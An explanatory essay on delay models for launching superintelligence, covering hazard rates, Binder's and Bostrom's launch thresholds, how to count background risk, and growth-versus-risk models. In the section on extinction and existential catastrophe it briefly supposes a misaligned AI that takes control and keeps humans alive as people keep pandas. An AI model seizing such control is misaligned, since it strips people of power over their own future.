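# Estimating background risk and safety progress in models of when to launch a dangerous technology

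## The decision to wait and the numbers it needs

A delay model is a small mathematical model of when to launch a technology that could destroy humanity on arrival but would remove many other dangers if the launch went well. The usual case is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. A bad launch might kill everyone or leave people permanently without control over their future, while a good one might give humanity the means to stop engineered plagues, deflect asteroids and cure most diseases. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but meanwhile everyone remains exposed to the dangers the technology would have removed.

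Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk, and that everything else (war, pandemics, asteroids) has a 1% chance each year of destroying humanity first. If humanity launches now, its chance of survival is 80%. If it waits a year, it must survive that year and then a launch with an 18% risk. Its chance of doing both is 0.99 × 0.82, or 81.2%, so waiting is better. Years later, when the launch risk is down to 5%, another year of research would remove only half a percentage point of it while adding a year of background risk, and the chance of survival would fall from 95% to 94.5%. The best launch date is somewhere in between, and it depends on the current launch risk, how fast research reduces it, and the yearly background risk.

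Published answers range from launching immediately to waiting many decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tabulated the best waiting time under 49 combinations of initial risk and research pace. In his simplest timing model, the best wait is 8 months if the initial risk is 20% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With an initial risk of 50% and the same research pace, it is 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 99% and research that removes 0.1% a year, it is 58 years. Nineteen of the 49 entries are "launch asap" and one is "never", but the calculations don't establish which entry describes the real world. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) estimated that even a 1,000-year delay would add little risk if the only other dangers were long-standing ones such as nuclear war and asteroids,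 though he thought new technologies made such a long wait unwise.

### State risk and step risk

These models rely on the distinction between state risk and step risk, which Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it builds up with time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a change and arises only when the change begins. Its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020).

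In McAleese's picture, state risk climbs slowly for as long as the dangerous condition lasts. The risk from superintelligence jumps at launch and then stays flat, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence (one that pursues good goals) can prevent all other catastrophes. It is a strong assumption that the risk stays flat after launch. If a successful launch removed only half of the other dangers, a year of waiting would add correspondingly less avoidable risk, since humanity would face the other half either way.

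Waiting always adds state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer. Some economic models treat technological progress as a series of dangerous experiments, each with a fixed risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that changing the dates of the experiments in such a model does not change the total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue against treating a halt as safe. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at any fixed level above zero, the probability of surviving forever is zero. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster. This is a good argument against stopping permanently, but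 a much weaker one against a ten-year delay, because the risk over ten years depends on how large the yearly chance is.

Dangers don't sort into the two kinds as cleanly as the definitions suggest. McAleese counts synthetic biology as a step risk, which humanity gets through once. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) instead treats the spread of advanced biotechnology as the start of a "time of perils", with a higher risk of death in every year it lasts, which makes it a state risk. Nuclear weapons were a step risk in 1945 and have been a state risk ever since. The classification matters because McAleese's remark about 1,000 years holds only for the dangers he classed as state risks.

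AI poses both state and step hazards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how to pace AI development. Gan assigns a state hazard to the AI systems already in use, which have more chances to do harm the longer they run, and a step hazard to each advance in capability. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless safety research improves in the meantime. A full pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the systems already in use remain dangerous. Most delay models simplify this to a single launch on a single day. Bostrom concedes that there may be no such day, only a series of gradual advances and deployments, but he expects the basic trade-off to still apply.

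### Hazard rates and three conversions

The sources state their risks per month, per year, per century or per launch, and a model needs them in one currency. That currency is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time, whereas probabilities do not. A hazard of 2% a year for a century adds up to a cumulative hazard of 2, which obviously cannot be a probability of 200%. The probability P that belongs to a cumulative hazard H is

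P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. For H = 2 this gives 86%. Gan works an example with a monthly hazard of 0.01. Twelve months of it add up to 0.12, which the formula turns into a chance of about 11%, a little under the 12% that plain addition would give. The formula also runs backwards: a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the hazard rate changes from year to year, H is the sum of the yearly values (strictly, the integral), and the formula stays the same.

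Authors who write about existential risk tend to give figures per century. The yearly hazard rate λ that would produce a probability P over a hundred years is

λ = −ln(1 − P) / 100

A risk of 10% per century converts to 0.105% a year, and dividing by a hundred gives 0.1%, which is close enough. At 50% per century, dividing gives 0.5% a year, well below the correct 0.69%. The formula also assumes that the risk is the same in every year of the century. An author who places most of a century's risk in the next thirty years implies a higher annual rate for the years in which a delay would fall. McAleese's estimates of the standing dangers add up to about 0.003% a year. Over 1,000 years, that gives a cumulative hazard of 0.03 and a 3% chance of catastrophe, which is small compared with his guess of 50% for a launch in 2022 but not negligible.

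The last conversion concerns safety progress. Let g be the fraction of the transition risk that a year of waiting removes. The same pace in continuous form is

r = −ln(1 − g)

and after t years an initial transition risk p0 has fallen to p0 × exp(−rt). With g = 10%, r is 0.105, and a risk of 20% falls to 7% in ten years. With g = 90%, r is 2.3; it is a rate, so nothing stops it from exceeding 1.

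Each year, g is the share of the remaining risk that is removed, not a number of percentage points, so it is easy to misread. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research would lower AI risk by about 1%, by which he means one percentage point a year from an initial 50%, so the risk reaches zero after fifty years. A g of 1% would leave a risk of 30% after the same fifty years. The row for a g of 1% in Bostrom's table therefore doesn't match McAleese's estimate.

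### Extinction, existential catastrophe and death

The probabilities in this literature refer to different events. Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is broader, and Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) follows Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI fully disempowers humanity, whether or not people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, imagines a misaligned AI that keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, as people keep giant pandas, in a future otherwise worth almost nothing. A permanent world dictatorship would be another catastrophe without extinction.

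Forecasters also use "catastrophe" for something much milder than either, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, and this choice of definition can change the estimate by a large factor. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and practised forecasters estimated such risks, one group put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%.

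Bostrom's model concerns individual deaths, including the roughly 170,000 that occur every day, mostly from disease and old age, without ending humanity. His launch risk is therefore the probability that AI kills everyone or, more generally, the expected share of the population that dies at launch. If a misaligned superintelligence took control but spared people, that outcome would add little to Bostrom's launch risk, though it would count fully in Carlsmith's estimate. Using an unadjusted estimate of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's model would therefore overstate the risk.

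### Two aims

A model also needs an aim, which can be impersonal or person-affecting. The impersonal aim is to maximise the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, counting all the generations that might follow. Under this aim, the risk added by a year's delay is the background hazard, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other sources. The person-affecting aim is to maximise the years of life of people now alive. Here the added risk is mainly ordinary mortality, which is far higher than the background hazard. Bostrom assumes an average remaining life of 40 years, which gives a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year.

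Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without a dangerous operation, so the operation can be worth having even at bad odds. If a good launch extended life expectancy to 1,400 years (the figure that follows if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old), launching at once would be better than never launching as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97%. That comparison leaves out the option of launching later. With that option included, waiting can be better than launching at once, which is why Bostrom's timing table includes waits of months or years.

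The best time to launch depends heavily on the aim, even when the initial risk and g stay fixed. With an initial risk of 50% and a g of 10%, Bostrom found a best wait of 9.4 years under the person-affecting aim. If the aim is instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 38 years. Two people who agree on every fact about AI safety could therefore disagree by nearly three decades about when to launch. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting aim is the right one. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and notes that most earlier models took the impersonal view.

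A weakness of the impersonal aim, as delay models use it, is that it sorts futures only into survival and catastrophe and treats all survivals as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* challenges this with a thought experiment in which a world government would cut the chance of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% worse through lasting authoritarian control. Maximising the chance of survival means choosing the government, although that leaves 95% of the future's value in expectation and the alternative leaves 99%. A model that counts only survival also misses how a long pause could change the quality of the future. The pause might make it worse if enforcement required an oppressive apparatus, a danger on Bostrom's list of ways pauses can go wrong, or better if people used the time to settle who should control the technology.

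### The inputs and the evidence for them

With the aim chosen, a delay model needs the following numbers.

- The natural hazard, the part of the background hazard that comes from asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like. The record of past natural catastrophes and the survival times of other mammal species give an upper bound, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite as less than one in 870,000 a year.
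- The yearly hazard from human causes. No human-caused extinction has ever happened to supply a frequency, so the figures come from forecasts and individual judgment; *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, for example, works back to a yearly rate from tournament forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100.
- The rival hazard c, the yearly rate at which a less careful developer would launch first, and the transition risk q of that developer's launch. Forecasters have estimated how far the leader is ahead: Gan quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a national lead of four to eight months. A lead measured in months is some guide to c and none to q.
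- The initial transition risk p0, if the launch were today. Surveys of AI researchers and the judgments of individual authors are the only direct evidence, and many of them answer another question. Ord's figure of 10% for this century already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, which is why McAleese, who wanted the risk of an immediate launch, went up to 50%.
- For the person-affecting aim, death rates before and after the launch, and perhaps a discount rate for later years of life. Life tables give present death rates with a precision that no other input comes near, while the rate after a launch is an assumption.
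- The risk-reduction rate, g or r. Researchers can measure how well a particular safety method works on existing AI systems, and experts can guess what a year of such work would do for a launch. No established method leads from the measurements to the guess. In Gan's words, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

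## How delay models turn the numbers into a date

Damon Binder published the simplest delay model in 2021. Its only inputs are the background hazard λ, the initial transition risk p0 and the risk-reduction rate r. Bostrom calls it "minimalist", and Gan applies the model's condition to decide whether a one-month pause in AI development is worthwhile.

### The launch threshold

Binder's model takes the impersonal aim. Humanity succeeds if it survives until the launch and the launch then goes well. With a background hazard of λ, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−λt). If a launch after t years would fail with probability p(t), the overall chance of success is

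W(t) = exp(−λt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. The first falls at a proportional rate of λ a year. The second, the safety of the launch, rises at a proportional rate of −p′(t) / (1 − p(t)), where p′(t) is the yearly change in the transition risk and is negative while research makes progress. A product of two factors grows as long as one gains proportionally more than the other loses, so waiting pays while

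−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > λ

In the example that opened the previous section, the first year of research raises launch safety from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. That justifies waiting a year if the background risk is 1% or 2% a year, but not if it is 3%.

To get a date, the model also needs a path for the transition risk. The usual choice is for research to remove the same fraction of the remaining risk each year, so that p(t) = p0 × exp(−rt). The yearly fall in risk is then r × p, and the condition for waiting becomes r × p / (1 − p) > λ. Solving for p shows that waiting pays as long as the transition risk is above

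p* = λ / (λ + r)

This is the launch threshold. The wait until the risk has fallen that far is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0 / p*)

and if the risk is already below the threshold, the best wait is zero. The initial risk p0 doesn't appear in the threshold. A more dangerous technology should launch later, but at the same final level of risk.

Binder's example has a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls by 10% a year. The threshold is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.94%. The transition risk takes 29 years to fall from an initial 20% to that threshold. With the opening example's background hazard of 1% a year, the threshold rises to 8.7% and the wait falls to just under 8 years.

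The exact launch date matters less than such precise answers suggest, because the probability of success changes little near the best date. In the 29-year case, an immediate launch succeeds with a probability of 80%. Waiting 10 years raises that to 92.1%, 20 years to 95.6% and 29 years to 96.2%, before it falls to 95.8% at year 40. Most of the benefit comes in the first decade, and launching ten years before or after the best date lowers the probability by less than one percentage point. People can therefore disagree widely about t* even if they roughly agree on the odds of survival.

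The model also sets an upper limit on the wait, regardless of the pace of research. Waiting is worse than launching today if humanity's chance of reaching the launch, exp(−λt), falls below the chance that a launch today would succeed, 1 − p0. The best wait is therefore shorter than −ln(1 − p0) / λ. For an initial risk of 20%, that limit is 223 years if the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and 22 years if it is 1%. If research makes no progress, the threshold rises to 100%, because under a constant background hazard, never launching eventually leads to catastrophe.

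The threshold also depends on whose survival counts. A government that puts its own risk of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year might use that figure for λ and accept a transition risk of up to 8.7%. For humanity as a whole, the hazard might be only 0.1% a year, which gives a threshold of about 1%.

### Counting years of life instead

Bostrom's version follows the person-affecting aim, so individual mortality takes the place of the extinction hazard. The death rate is m0 = 1/40 a year before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by the rate. If the launch comes after t years, a person can expect to live

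E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 t)) / m0 + exp(−m0 t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

more years. The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive for the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

For someone alive at time t, a further year of waiting has three effects. It brings one more year of ordinary life. It makes the launch safer, which is worth r × p / m1 years. And it carries a chance m0 of dying before the launch and missing what the launch offers, a loss of m0 × (1 − p) / m1 years. At the best launch date the gains equal the loss:

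1 + r × p / m1 = m0 × (1 − p) / m1

Solving for p gives the person-affecting threshold, and the waiting time follows as before:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

One entry in Bostrom's table assumes an initial risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk a year. Here r is 0.1054, m0 + r is 0.1304 and m0 − m1 is 0.0243, which puts the threshold at 18.6%. The risk has to fall only from 20% to 18.6%, which takes ln(0.20 / 0.186) / 0.1054 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months, as in the table. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, however, the table gives 14.3 years and the formula gives 31.4. The 14.3 is probably a copying error, since the same figure appears in the neighbouring column for 80%.

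Waiting the recommended 8.1 months is barely better here than launching immediately. An immediate launch gives an expected 1,120 years of life (80% of 1,400), and waiting adds about ten months to that, less than a tenth of one percent.

Bostrom's threshold is 18.6%, and Binder's formula gives nearly the same figure, 19.2%, when m0 replaces λ, because m1 is so small compared with m0. The large gap between the two models therefore comes almost entirely from the yearly hazard, which is 2.5% in Bostrom's model and 0.1% in Binder's.

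An average death rate also hides a conflict of interest, because the old and the ill have less time to wait. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, the best wait is 9.4 years for Bostrom's average person. The same formula gives about 4 months for someone with 10 years left to live, and 12.7 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worse off, the best date for society moves earlier, because poor and sick people have less to lose and less time left.

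Even with the same initial risk and pace of research, the best wait depends on how people value a very long life. Bostrom adds a discount rate ρ, which makes each later year of life count for less and changes the threshold to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r). A rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait from 8.1 months to 2.6 years, because discounting reduces the value of the centuries that a good launch would add far more than it reduces the value of the next few decades, which a bad launch would destroy. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to zero. If people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lifespans, it rises to 1.1 years.

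### How errors in the inputs move the date

Some of the sensitivity is visible in the algebra before any data come in. Written out in full, Binder's waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × [ln p0 + ln(λ + r) − ln λ]

The inputs appear as logarithms, so what counts is the factor by which an estimate is wrong. The rates of change are

- 1/r for each unit of ln p0,
- −1/(λ + r) for each unit of ln λ.

In Binder's example, multiplying the initial risk by about 2.7 (one unit of a natural logarithm) lengthens the wait by 1/r, or 9.5 years, and multiplying the background hazard by the same factor shortens it by about 1/(λ + r), or 9.4 years. For a doubling, the changes are 6.6 and 6.5 years. As long as λ is small compared with r, an error by a given factor in the initial risk moves the date by nearly the same amount as an equal error in the background hazard, but in the opposite direction.

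The background hazard is more uncertain than p0, however. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so a p0 estimate of 20% can be too low by at most a factor of five, which would move the date by 15 years in this example. The background hazard has no comparably close limit. Estimates of it can differ by factors of hundreds, and each factor of ten moves the date by roughly 21 years. Under the person-affecting aim, most of this uncertainty disappears because death rates are well known, and the date then depends mainly on p0 and r.

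These rates of change apply only while the transition risk is above the threshold. Below it, the best wait is zero, and small corrections to the inputs don't change that.

A higher risk-reduction rate, r, can lengthen or shorten the wait. Faster progress lengthens it by lowering the threshold, because each further year of research reduces risk by more, which makes it worth continuing to a lower level of risk. It also shortens the wait, because the risk falls to any given level sooner. Differentiating t* with respect to r shows that faster progress lengthens the wait overall if the best wait is currently shorter than 1/(λ + r) years, and shortens it if the best wait is longer than that. The same test holds in Bostrom's model, with m0 in place of λ.

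With an initial risk of 20%, his formula gives an immediate launch if research removes less than about 9.2% of the risk a year. The best wait is 8.1 months at 10% a year, peaks at 3.3 years at about 24%, then falls to 2.6 years at 50% and 9.5 months at 99%. When progress is slow, the safety gained by waiting is too small to make up for the people who would die in the meantime. The wait shortens again when progress is fast because research removes most of the risk within months, leaving little to gain from further delay.

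In Binder's model the peak is much higher. With the same initial risk and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is zero if research removes less than about 0.4% of the risk annually, and about 79 years if it removes 1%. Someone who thinks safety research is slow, but doesn't know whether it removes 0.3% or 1% a year, therefore can't tell whether to launch now or wait about 79 years. The stakes are again smaller than the dates suggest, because at 1% a year, waiting the full 79 years raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%.

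### The assumptions behind the formulas

Exponential decline is a convenient assumption, and the date depends heavily on it. McAleese's risk estimate instead falls in a straight line, from 50% to zero in 50 years. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, each year of waiting during that decline removes more risk than it adds, so the best wait is the full 50 years. If the risk fell exponentially with the same first-year improvement, from 50% to 49%, the best wait would be about 117 years, because each year removes less risk than the one before.

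An exponential path also assumes that enough research can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. If 5 percentage points of the risk can never be removed, the wait in Binder's example with an initial risk of 20% shortens only from 29 years to 27, but the risk at launch rises from 0.9% to 5.9%.

Progress could also come in bursts. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a finished system that they can study directly and use for safety research. In his extended model, weeks or months of rapid progress are followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, then several slower years and a long tail of very slow gains. The best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The phases and their speeds are his assumptions, but uneven progress can make the simple rule fail, because the rule compares gains and losses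 only at the present moment. Suppose the risk is 20%, and research achieves nothing for five years and then halves it. With a background hazard of 1% a year, following the rule would mean launching at once with an 80% chance of success, although waiting five years would raise the chance to 86%.

The formulas hold the background hazard constant too. Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall around the arrival of near-superintelligent systems, because such systems could spread bioweapons or provoke a war, while new medicines need years of trials. Doubling the death rate modestly shortens the pauses in his model. A medical breakthrough would lengthen them, and effective anti-ageing treatment could postpone the best launch date considerably. In Gan's model, the hazard of waiting changes with the capability of the AI systems already in use.

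Both models reduce the transition to a single launch and let one decision-maker choose any date from the first day on. That choice is no longer free if a rival might launch first, which adds another drawback to waiting. Both models also assume that the decision-maker knows the transition risk. When Bostrom drops this assumption, he starts with seven equally likely levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, and adds a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. It is then better to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing than to fix a date in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

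Finally, Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends the danger. In Bostrom's model, people who survive the launch still die at the rate m1, but they face no second launch and no later loss of control.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Economists have also studied a related problem. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Switching the AI off ends both the danger and the extra growth. The danger builds up while the AI is running, whereas in Binder's model it builds up before the AI is launched.

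Jones assumes that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and considers yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, both of which he calls "completely made up". Another year of running the AI is worthwhile as long as consumption growth exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today that value is about 6. With a 1% risk, society should continue until the value reaches 10, which happens sooner if the benefit of extra consumption declines faster. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, it takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. If the benefit declines faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% total chance of extinction. With a 2% risk, society should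 never switch the AI on in either case.

Jones also considers a one-off risk at launch, where the only choice is to launch now or never. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, an AI that delivers 10% growth justifies a 4.9% chance of extinction. If it also halves death rates, the acceptable chance rises to 29%. As in Bostrom's model, longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk, because extra consumption soon loses its value to people who are already rich. Neither calculation lets safety improve with time. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered, but he doesn't model that possibility.

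Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off, and a pause during which the AI's yearly risk falls exponentially. Ordinary growth alone weakens the case for taking the risk, and in the most affected case it cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden first found that a pause is worthwhile only if safety improves fairly fast and either the benefits of consumption level off slowly or the discount rate is low. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly stopped at local optima. The corrected version gives pauses in some cases where the original had none, so his original figures understate the case for pausing.

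Houlden's pause lowers a risk that recurs every year the AI runs, whereas a delay in Binder's model lowers a risk that humanity takes once. Houlden's version still has a counterpart to the background hazard. A 1% yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect as discounting the future by 1% a year, because there is only a 99% chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit due next year.

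## Which dangers count as the cost of waiting

The cost of waiting includes only the dangers that a successful launch would remove or reduce. Dangers that would continue unchanged even after a perfect launch don't count, because launching earlier would not spare anyone from them. Dangers from the launch itself should not be counted again if the model already includes them in its transition risk. The cost of a year's delay is the yearly hazard before the transition minus the yearly hazard that would remain after a successful one.

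### Subtracting what would remain

The subtraction follows from the survival formula. Let λ1 be the yearly hazard that remains after a successful launch. To be alive at some distant date T, humanity has to survive t years of waiting, then the launch, then T − t years at the remaining hazard. The probability is

exp(−λt) × (1 − p(t)) × exp(−λ1(T − t))

which rearranges to

exp(−λ1T) × exp(−(λ − λ1)t) × (1 − p(t))

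The launch date does not affect the first factor, and the rest is Binder's formula with λ − λ1 in place of λ. A danger that even a superintelligence could not prevent adds the same amount to λ and λ1, so it cancels out of λ − λ1.

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch removes all of the background hazard (λ1 = 0). In his example, which starts from an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is then 29 years. If a successful launch removed only half of the background hazard, the best wait would be 36 years. If it removed none, waiting would add no risk, and humanity should keep waiting for as long as research makes any progress.

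How much of this risk a superintelligence would remove is a matter of opinion. McAleese expects an aligned one to deal with asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, either by inventing defences or by settling space so that civilization could outlive the Earth. Bostrom expects it to help avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Neither gives a percentage. Whether the protection arrives immediately matters less. If the defences took five years to build, humanity would be exposed for five years after launch whatever date it chose, so the best date would stay the same.

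Bostrom's person-affecting threshold already includes the subtraction, as m0 − m1, and his results depend heavily on it. In one variant, a good launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat, so two thirds of present mortality would continue after the launch. Launching now would then be better than never launching only if the risk were below 33%, compared with 97% if life expectancy rose to his usual 1,400 years. In his timing formula, with the 20% initial risk and 10% progress used above, replacing 1,400 years with 60 lengthens the best wait from 8 months to almost 11 years.

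### Counting AI twice

Most published totals of existential risk include AI. Someone who uses such a total as the background hazard counts the danger of AI twice, once as a reason to make the launch safer and again as a reason to hurry. Ord's estimates, which McAleese uses, list the dangers separately, which makes the error easy to see.

| Danger | Ord's probability of existential catastrophe this century |
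|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

If the dangers are independent, their combined risk is about 18% for the century, or 0.20% a year. Without AI, it is 8.7%, or 0.09% a year. In the 29-year example, using the full total as λ gives a best wait of 23 years, and leaving AI out gives 30. Wrongly including AI in λ always shortens the wait, and the error grows with the estimate of AI risk, so it would push the people most afraid of AI hardest towards launching it early.

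A single overall figure is harder to correct. Trammell and Aschenbrenner list AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change among the things that have raised the risk of existential catastrophe. In their simulation they set the present hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern published in 2007. Their definition therefore includes AI, but the 2007 figure probably includes little risk from AI, and nobody can say how much to subtract.

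Leaving AI out may still not give the right number, because the model requires the hazard in a world without superintelligence, and forecasters looking at a whole century rarely assume such a world. Suppose a forecaster expects a successful launch around the middle of the century to end engineered pandemics and most other dangers. Nearly all of the 8.7% would then fall in the first fifty years, at 0.18% a year, which is twice the rate implied by an even spread over the century. A question that explicitly ruled out superintelligence would avoid this problem.

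### Misuse, war and bioweapons

A danger belongs in the background hazard if waiting longer means more exposure to it and a successful launch would end it. This can include dangers that involve AI, because existing AI systems can contribute to a catastrophe while humanity waits for a safer superintelligence. Dangers that the launch itself would cause, whatever its date, belong in the transition risk.

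By this test, misuse of systems weaker than superintelligence is a background danger. Bostrom lists it among the drawbacks of a pause, which would prolong the world's exposure to existing AI that more advanced AI could help control. Misuse of the superintelligence itself, for instance to seize power, is part of the transition risk. Questions about "catastrophe caused by AI" usually combine the two risks. Anyone who estimates p0 from the answers should subtract the risk from weaker systems before adding it to λ.

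The size of this hazard depends on how capable AI is when development stops. A pause today would leave the world with today's systems. Bostrom often recommends a late pause, between finishing a system and deploying it widely. Humanity would then live alongside much more capable AI, and the background hazard would be higher. Bostrom sees this as a reason to keep late pauses short.

War over AI can be a risk of launching or a risk of waiting. Suppose that a launch would provoke a rival state to attack, with a 2% chance of destroying humanity, and that this chance is the same whenever the launch happens. The risk multiplies the probability of success by 0.98 on every possible date, so it makes the future worse but leaves the best wait at 29 years. Suppose instead that rivalry over AI carries a 2% chance per decade of a war that destroys humanity, until someone launches successfully. This adds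 0.2% a year to the background hazard and shortens the best wait to 19 years.

The risk of war also depends on how humanity waits. Bostrom warns that an international pause could start a conflict if countries accused one another of cheating. That risk counts against waiting under such an agreement, but not against every delay. McAleese thinks a great-power war is unlikely to be an existential catastrophe in itself. He worries more that it would end cooperation and speed up technological competition, making the eventual launch more dangerous. That harm belongs in the transition risk, or in the chance that a careless rival launches first, and adding it to λ as well would count it twice.

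Bioweapons that existing AI makes easier to produce are mostly a background danger, because the tools remain available during a pause and an aligned superintelligence might provide a defence. The same attack could appear in separate forecasts of engineered pandemics, AI catastrophe and AI misuse, but it should count only once. An estimate of λ should also allow for better vaccines and faster detection of new diseases, which would lower the hazard during the wait even without superintelligence.

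### A background hazard that changes

The argument doesn't require λ to be constant. If λ varies, the rule for waiting uses its current value. In the 29-year example, a background hazard that starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years shortens the best wait to about 18 years.

McAleese expects most of the increase to come from technologies that don't exist yet. Nuclear weapons have been available to only a few states, but he thinks synthetic biology could eventually let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. He has an argument for building superintelligence sooner, because if it comes first, humanity faces one dangerous transition and an aligned AI can help with the rest, rather than humanity having to get through all the others unaided and then face AI as well. But he says hurrying also leaves less time to make AI safe.

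A one-off danger of this kind can change the best launch date abruptly. Suppose that in the 29-year example a new technology will arrive in ten years and bring a single 3% chance of catastrophe unless superintelligence is there to prevent it. Launching just before the technology arrives has a 92.1% chance of success, while accepting the risk and launching in year 29 has a 93.3% chance, so humanity should wait. If the risk is 5% instead, waiting until year 29 has only a 91.4% chance of success, and the best date moves nineteen years earlier, to just before the technology arrives.

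McAleese would rather change the order in which technologies arrive without rushing AI. Under "differential technological development", an idea from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, humanity slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones. If that worked, humanity could delay AI without the background hazard rising. He admits that the coordination would be hard. He still advises against delays of hundreds of years, because he expects safety research to have diminishing returns while the other technologies keep arriving.

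The person-affecting hazard can also change, and expecting a change can affect the best launch date before it happens. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch might then make sense, because five years at the present death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it carry about the same risk of death as 9.5 years now. But a lower death rate does not always lengthen the wait by much. When Bostrom cuts the rate to 1 in 1,400 from the moment a finished system exists, most of his recommended pauses grow only moderately, because he assumes that the quickest safety gains come early and that people discount later years of life by 3% a year. Even if nobody died, it could eventually be worth launching to make life better.

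### Why wealth might lower the hazard

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the hazard to fall in the long run, even if every new technology is dangerous. In their model, technology determines how much a society could consume, A. A planner decides what share x of this to consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly hazard is

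hazard = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. The model assumes that β is larger than α, which means that a society could make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly and their future is not yet worth much to them. The hazard therefore rises with technology. Later, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and survival is worth more, so the planner spends a growing share on safety and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", using economists' term for a curve that rises and then falls.

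Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, but its sum over time still grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the end. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero.

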